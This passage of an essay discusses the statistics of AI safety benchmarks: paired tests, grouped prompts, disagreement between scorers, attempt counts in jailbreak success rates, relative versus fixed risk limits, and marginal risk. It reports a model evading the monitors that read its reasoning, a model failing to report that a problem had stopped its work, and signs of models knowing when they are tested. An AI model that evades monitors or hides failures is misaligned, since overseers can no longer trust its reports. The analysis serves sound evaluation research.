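The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of these prompts would be as likely to count against one as against the other, and the probability that all five would count against the same model is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.06. The interval in the last row excludes 0, but it relies on an approximation that is poor with only five differing prompts, so the exact test is safer. Even in the most favourable case, 200 prompts leave some doubt about whether the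 difference is real.

The same arithmetic gives the number of prompts the test needed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines the smallest detectable difference as 2.8 standard errors, because a test would detect a true difference of that size 80% of the time. Detecting a 2.5-point gap between these failure rates takes about 785 prompts without pairing, but only about 306 with pairing if the new model fails only where the baseline does. Pairing requires the baseline's result on every prompt, so a published average is not enough.

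### Prompts that come in groups

Many tests include paraphrases or translations of the same request. Like the days of one flood, these items are not independent. If the prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then:

**effective number of items = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

With 200 prompts in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the effective number of prompts is 200/3, or about 67. The standard errors are √3, or about 1.7, times as large as the simple formula gives. Miller found that they were about 3 times as large on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

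Kaplan handled this problem as the hydrologists did, by resampling whole groups. His test looks for changes in a model's behaviour after further training, and two of its three parts each have 30 questions in six paraphrases. He resampled each question with all its paraphrases instead of resampling the 180 prompts individually. He also collected two sets of answers from each model. Across 40 versions of the models, the two sets typically differed by about three points on one part of the test, although the true difference was 0. A developer can easily run the same check, and should distrust any difference from the baseline that is no larger than the difference between two runs of one model.

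Resampling groups doesn't help much if there are very few of them. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual corrections then give standard errors that are too small, and that some benchmarks draw all their items from two to ten sources. Asking each prompt several times doesn't solve the problem either, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not in the choice of prompts.

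### Same responses, five scorers

Even a very large test can produce a false gap if the two scores come from different judges. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much this matters, using five benchmarks that all base their categories of harm on AI providers' usage policies. They separated each benchmark into a set of prompts and a scorer, which includes the judge, its instructions and the threshold for calling a response unsafe. They then scored every set of prompts with every scorer, for 25 combinations.

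The study tested 13 open models: four standard assistants, three versions modified to stop refusing, and six that other developers had trained further, for example on finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers labelled that same response, so differences between scorers can't come from chance variation in the answers.

| Scorer | A response is unsafe if it | Unsafe rate on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts | Variation across prompt sets |
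|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | gives some kind of answer | 97% | – |
| StrongREJECT | is specific and convincing, and not a refusal | 45% | 0.142 |
| HarmEval | raises an ethical concern | 35% | 0.139 |
| HEx-PHI | gets 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking the policy | 29% | 0.090 |
| JailbreakBench | contains specific harmful details | 12% | 0.056 |

The last column is the average standard deviation of the unsafe rate when the prompts change and the scorer stays the same. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that strict thresholds and explicit rules make a scorer more stable. JailbreakBench's low figure may also reflect its low unsafe rates, which leave less room for variation.

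Changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. The scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive rather than conclusive. The judge, its instructions and the threshold always changed together, so the study can't show which of them caused the differences.

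The rankings were stable at the extremes but not in the middle. Excluding the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which called almost everything unsafe, Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two of the models modified to stop refusing always ranked among the four least safe. One finance model's rank varied across nine positions. The middle ranks matter most in practice, because few buyers need a test to tell a standard assistant from a model modified to stop refusing.

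Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the subject. Fraud benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. The average for privacy benchmarks was only 0.29, so a model that beats its baseline on one privacy test may do worse than its baseline on another.

### Rerunning the baseline

Suppose a developer copies a baseline of 45% from an older paper that used StrongREJECT's scorer, then scores a new model with HEx-PHI's scorer and gets 29%. The table shows that this 16-point improvement could appear even if every response were the same. The developer should rerun the baseline with HEx-PHI's scorer.

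A score and its baseline also have to be measured in the same settings. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested seven models that process images on the same prompts with and without tools. All seven refused less often with tools on all three datasets. On one dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 prompts only without tools and 96 only with them. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, he found no detectable difference in how often they declined extra power or resources. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice declined 30 points less often.

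If a provider has withdrawn the baseline model, evaluators can still score its stored responses with the new judge. This removes score differences caused by using different judges, but not those caused by using different settings.

Using the same judge for both models is necessary but not always sufficient. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when they affect both models equally. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when they don't. The rate that a judge reports is:

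**reported rate = true rate × share of real failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe responses wrongly flagged**

In their example, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. It nevertheless reports failure rates of 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

- **System A:** 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46
- **System B:** 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

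The judge flags more of system B's responses, whether or not they are harmful. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so people should check a sample of the labels for each system separately.

The usual standard errors also leave out variation from the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) included variation from the judge and its prompt wording. He found that ordinary standard errors in his safety and ideology applications were 53–70% too small, so the correct ones were about two to three times as large. Adding more test items doesn't reduce this part of the error, but averaging over several judges and prompt wordings can.

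### One attempt or ten?

Some safety tests report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a person or program gets around a model's safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, with the same kind of requests, number of attempts and definition of success. They liken a mismatch to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

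The number of attempts can change the result enormously. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so at least one succeeds about 40% of the time. A developer who tested the old model with ten attempts per request and the new model with one could report a fall from 40% to 5% without having made the model any safer.

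Readers usually can't undo this with the formula, because requests differ. All three invented models below have a success rate of 5% with one attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every request | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% on half the requests, 0% on the rest | 5% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% on one request in 20, 0% on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

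Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they ran a model under 49 settings. The rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% under most of them, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts varied widely.

In one published comparison, one method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first score was based on 392 responses to each request and the second on only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison does not show which method is more effective.

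Another study gave each of 17 methods about 50 attempts per request and compared them with a baseline of one unmodified attempt. On Llama 2 7B, the best method reached 88% and the baseline 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts, it reached 83%. They used their own judge and model settings, so the remaining five-point gap is uncertain, but most of the original 57-point gap probably came from the unequal number of attempts.

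The definition of success needs the same scrutiny. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from that study and found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

The right number of attempts depends on the threat. A provider that suspends accounts after a few harmful requests may care most about the first three attempts, while someone who has downloaded a model can try thousands of times. Publishing the rate at several values of k, the number of attempts, covers both cases if the baseline gets the same number of attempts. Effort also matters in capability tests, where a new model's gain can look larger than it is if testers don't draw out the baseline model's full ability.

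## Should a model be judged against other models or against a fixed limit?

A model can be safer than its rival and still not be safe enough to release. Suppose a new model answers 4% of harmful requests and its closest rival answers 8%. The new model fails half as often, but if people send it a million harmful requests, it will still answer 40,000 of them. A company choosing between the two models needs the comparison, but the public cares more about the 40,000 harmful answers, a number that doesn't depend on the rival's score.

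Comparisons between models are popular partly because a model's total risk is hard to measure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. It is easier to estimate how much a model changes the risk than how large the risk is. Established risk management starts from a limit instead. An organisation first sets criteria for acceptable risk, then reduces the risk until it meets them (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

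### How AILuminate grades models

MLCommons, a consortium of researchers and engineers from industry and universities, runs a safety benchmark whose grades are mostly relative. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, presented a trial version with 43,090 prompts on seven kinds of hazard. They warned readers not to judge real systems by it and withheld the names of the models they tested. Version 1.0, which Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren (2025) introduce in *AILuminate*, followed in December 2024. MLCommons grades a model in four steps:

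1. **Count violations.** Find the percentage of the model's responses that break the benchmark's safety standard, both overall and for each kind of hazard.
2. **Build a reference.** Among open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with fewer than 15 billion parameters, take the two that do best on the benchmark and combine them into one reference system.
3. **Compare.** Divide the model's violation rate by the reference system's rate. The result decides the four lower grades.
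4. **Check the fixed limit.** Give the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of the responses are violations.

The last two columns show what the grades would mean with two invented reference systems, one with violations in 2% of its responses and the other in 0.5%.

| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | Reference at 2% | Reference at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 6% | Over 1.5% |
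| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 3–6% | 0.75–1.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 1–3% | 0.25–0.75% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | Under 1% | Under 0.25% |
| Excellent | No comparison | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A model with violations in 1.8% of its responses would be graded Good against the first reference and Poor against the second. If small open-weight models improved that much and MLCommons updated the reference, the model's grade would fall by two steps even though its behaviour had not changed. One of the consortium's original aims was to track changes in AI safety over time, and readers need the violation rates as well as the grades to do that.

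Excellent is the only absolute grade, and its limit could still change, since MLCommons describes it as the "current ideal goal". A program that refused every request would earn an Excellent, because the grades depend only on violations.

The grades also depend on how hard people try to get a harmful answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but that every model tested became less safe when given prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

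### Safe reference models in the EU

The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply. The Code covers large-scale risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

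A safe reference model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- **Status:** it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
- **Visibility:** the developer making the comparison knows enough about the model. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for other models if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.
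- **No warning signs:** there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable.

A new model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model if it meets three conditions. Its developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm. The developer must also know of no difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. Finally, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. As in other dangerous-capability tests, under-elicitation could make the new model look safer than it is, but the Code requires serious efforts to prevent this and a safety margin for measurement errors.

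With this status, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent evaluations before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the status covers every large-scale risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for the developer's most capable models. If the reference model later loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

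Even with this comparison, the developer must apply an absolute test before release, deciding whether each risk is acceptable under criteria that include a safety margin. Developers write these criteria themselves, so two companies could set different limits for the same risk. The reference model may not have passed such a test, since a model released before July 2025 can qualify as a reference without one.

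The wording also seems to allow chains of comparisons. If model B is similarly safe to model A and completes its own assessment, it can become the reference for model C. If a half-point increase counted as negligible and each model scored half a point higher than the last, the tenth successor would score five points above the original. Each model in the chain must have an acceptable level of risk, which limits how far scores can drift, but nobody outside the company needs to have evaluated any of them.

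### GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6 Astra

An earlier model is the most convenient baseline for a developer because it can run both models on the same tests. OpenAI made this kind of comparison in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to report that a problem, such as a missing file, had prevented it from doing the work. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made these omissions much less common.

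Without the earlier model's results, OpenAI could not have known that the omissions had become more frequent. An average over all the tests might also have hidden the change, because the improvement in office work would have offset it.

The comparison is less informative about whether GPT-6.2 Astra is safe, because the answer depends on how safe GPT-6 Astra was. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than the still older GPT-5.6 Sol. But when testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, the results indicated that it could evade the monitors that read its written reasoning. A successor that only matched GPT-6 Astra would have the same weakness.

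A review on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol but rejected broad claims about alignment based on scores from everyday tasks. A model can also behave better in tests without behaving better elsewhere. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. If it did know, equal scores could hide worse behaviour in real use.

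Small declines in safety can also go unnoticed when each model is compared only with the one before it. If a test cannot detect a change of less than two percentage points, five updates in a row could each look harmless while the failure rate rose by almost ten points. Comparing the fifth update with the original model would reveal the change.

### What does a release add?

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools and models. Those who favor judging models by marginal risk argue that it is the part a developer can control. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers a new open-weight model's added risk minimal if the model only offers abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that developers'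 safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools" and the harm could be severe. Strict rules for a model that adds no risk would burden its users without protecting anyone.

Marginal risk is the increase over existing risk, so it depends on what the developer counts as existing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, the company's own. The paper recommends using marginal risk mainly for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for new ones. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more victims for a common crime than for a rare one.

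The main objection is that small increases accumulate. Suppose there are 1,000 successful cyberattacks a year before any AI models exist, and each of five releases raises the number by 10%:

| Release | Attacks a year | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1,210 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 1,331 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 1,464 | 10% | 46% |
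| 5 | 1,611 | 10% | 61% |

Suppose there would be 1,000 attacks without AI, and each new release raises the number by 10%. After eight releases, the number would have more than doubled. A rule that allowed each release to add up to 15% to the existing level would approve every release. If the 15% were measured from the level without AI, the rule would block the second release. A fixed limit of 1,400 attacks would block the fourth. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum has warned of such "risk creep".

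Defenders can reply that the increases aren't always cumulative. If five equally capable models appear and each attacker needs only one, the first might raise the number of attacks by 10% and the other four might add none. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this. Attackers must know about the model already available, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can be more dangerous in combination.

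The reply doesn't work for accidents, which become more common as more people use unsafe models. It also doesn't work for loss of control. If each of five models had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance of at least one escaping would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

A comparison on release day can also miss later harm. The open-weight framework cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as an example. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get around a model's safeguards, and others can weaken those safeguards by training the model further after its release.

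### When a rival releases a riskier model

Some developers use their competitors' models as the baseline. Of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that referred to this approach, explicitly or by implication:

| Developer | What its framework provided |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
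| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security for a model that could do little more than less secure public models |
| Meta | A model was critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
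| Amazon | It asked whether a model added materially to public research and existing tools |

Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set stricter conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) confirmed that the company's Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, remained the foundation of its approach.

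These conditions are hard to check. A developer may not know what a rival's model can do or which safeguards it has, and competition gives the developer a reason to assume the worst. A developer can also have difficulty judging its own model. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

Meta's definition also creates a problem when two companies release equally dangerous models. An attack might be possible with either one, so neither would be essential to it and neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

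The choice of competitor matters as much as the decision to compare. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If a safer train enters service, later trains must be at least as safe. When AI developers compare themselves with a reckless rival, the least careful company sets the standard. The EU Code already lets developers skip its security requirements for a model that is less capable than some open-weight model. Stealing such a model would gain a thief little, but the exemption will cover increasingly dangerous models as open-weight ones improve.

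### Limits set before the model runs

Hydrologists can also judge a model without comparing it to other models. Beven (2005) warned that the search for an optimal model can distract from whether any model is acceptable. He and others developed "limits of acceptability", a range around the observations that a model's predictions must stay within. Hydrologists set the range before running the model, based on how far they can trust the data.

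Beven, Page and colleagues (2024), in *UPH Problem 20*, applied the method to the River Kent in northern England, where they wanted to predict floods:

1. **Measure past storms.** For each storm, divide the volume of water that ran off into the river by the volume of rain. This ratio should not exceed 1, but some storms on the Kent had higher values, which points to errors in the rainfall or flow records.
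2. **Find similar storms.** For the storm under test, collect the ratios from past storms with similar rainfall, peak flow and wetness beforehand.
3. **Set the limits.** Use the range that covers 95% of these ratios to calculate the highest and lowest acceptable flows.
4. **Run the model.** Reject it if its flows fall outside the limits.

Suppose a storm has a ratio of 0.6, and similar storms range from 0.45 to 0.75. Dividing that range by 0.6 gives limits of 0.75 and 1.25 times the recorded flow, so if the recorded flow is 100 units, the model may predict anything from 75 to 125. Less consistent records would give wider limits.

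Beven and colleagues tried 100,000 random sets of parameters for one model:

| Requirement | Parameter sets accepted |
|---|---|
| Stay within the limits at every time step | 0 |
| Stay within them at the 26 highest peaks, allowing two hours for timing errors | 3,349 |
| Stay within them at 95% or more of the higher flows, with the same allowance | 2,064 |

Some of the rejected sets had an NSE above 0.9, and none of these was among the 2,064. They fitted the whole record well but tended to predict the peaks less accurately. A ranking by NSE would have put them first, even though the limits showed they were unsuitable for predicting floods. A fixed limit can also reject every candidate, which a ranking cannot do because it always puts one first.

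A sceptic could object that the two looser requirements let a model pass after it had failed the strict one. Beven and colleagues justify the timing allowance by saying that the original limits covered only errors in volume, and the focus on high flows fits the purpose of predicting floods. Still, a limit is less convincing if researchers relax it after seeing the results. The method also suits only rivers that respond quickly to rain, and poor data make the test easier to pass. The Kent catchment has no rain gauges on its higher ground, so when every set fails, the cause may be the data rather than the model.

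A fixed limit should depend on how much harm is tolerable, but evaluators can check it only with enough responses and an accurate judge. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 independent responses without a failure, because a model that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of producing that result. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses, even a model that never fails will appear to fail 0.5% of the time and exceed the limit.

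The same judge could still compare two models. If it catches every real failure, a model that fails 0.05% of the time will have a reported rate of about 0.55%, and one that fails 1% of the time will have a rate of about 1.5%. The ranking is correct, but both models appear to be over the limit even though the first is under it.
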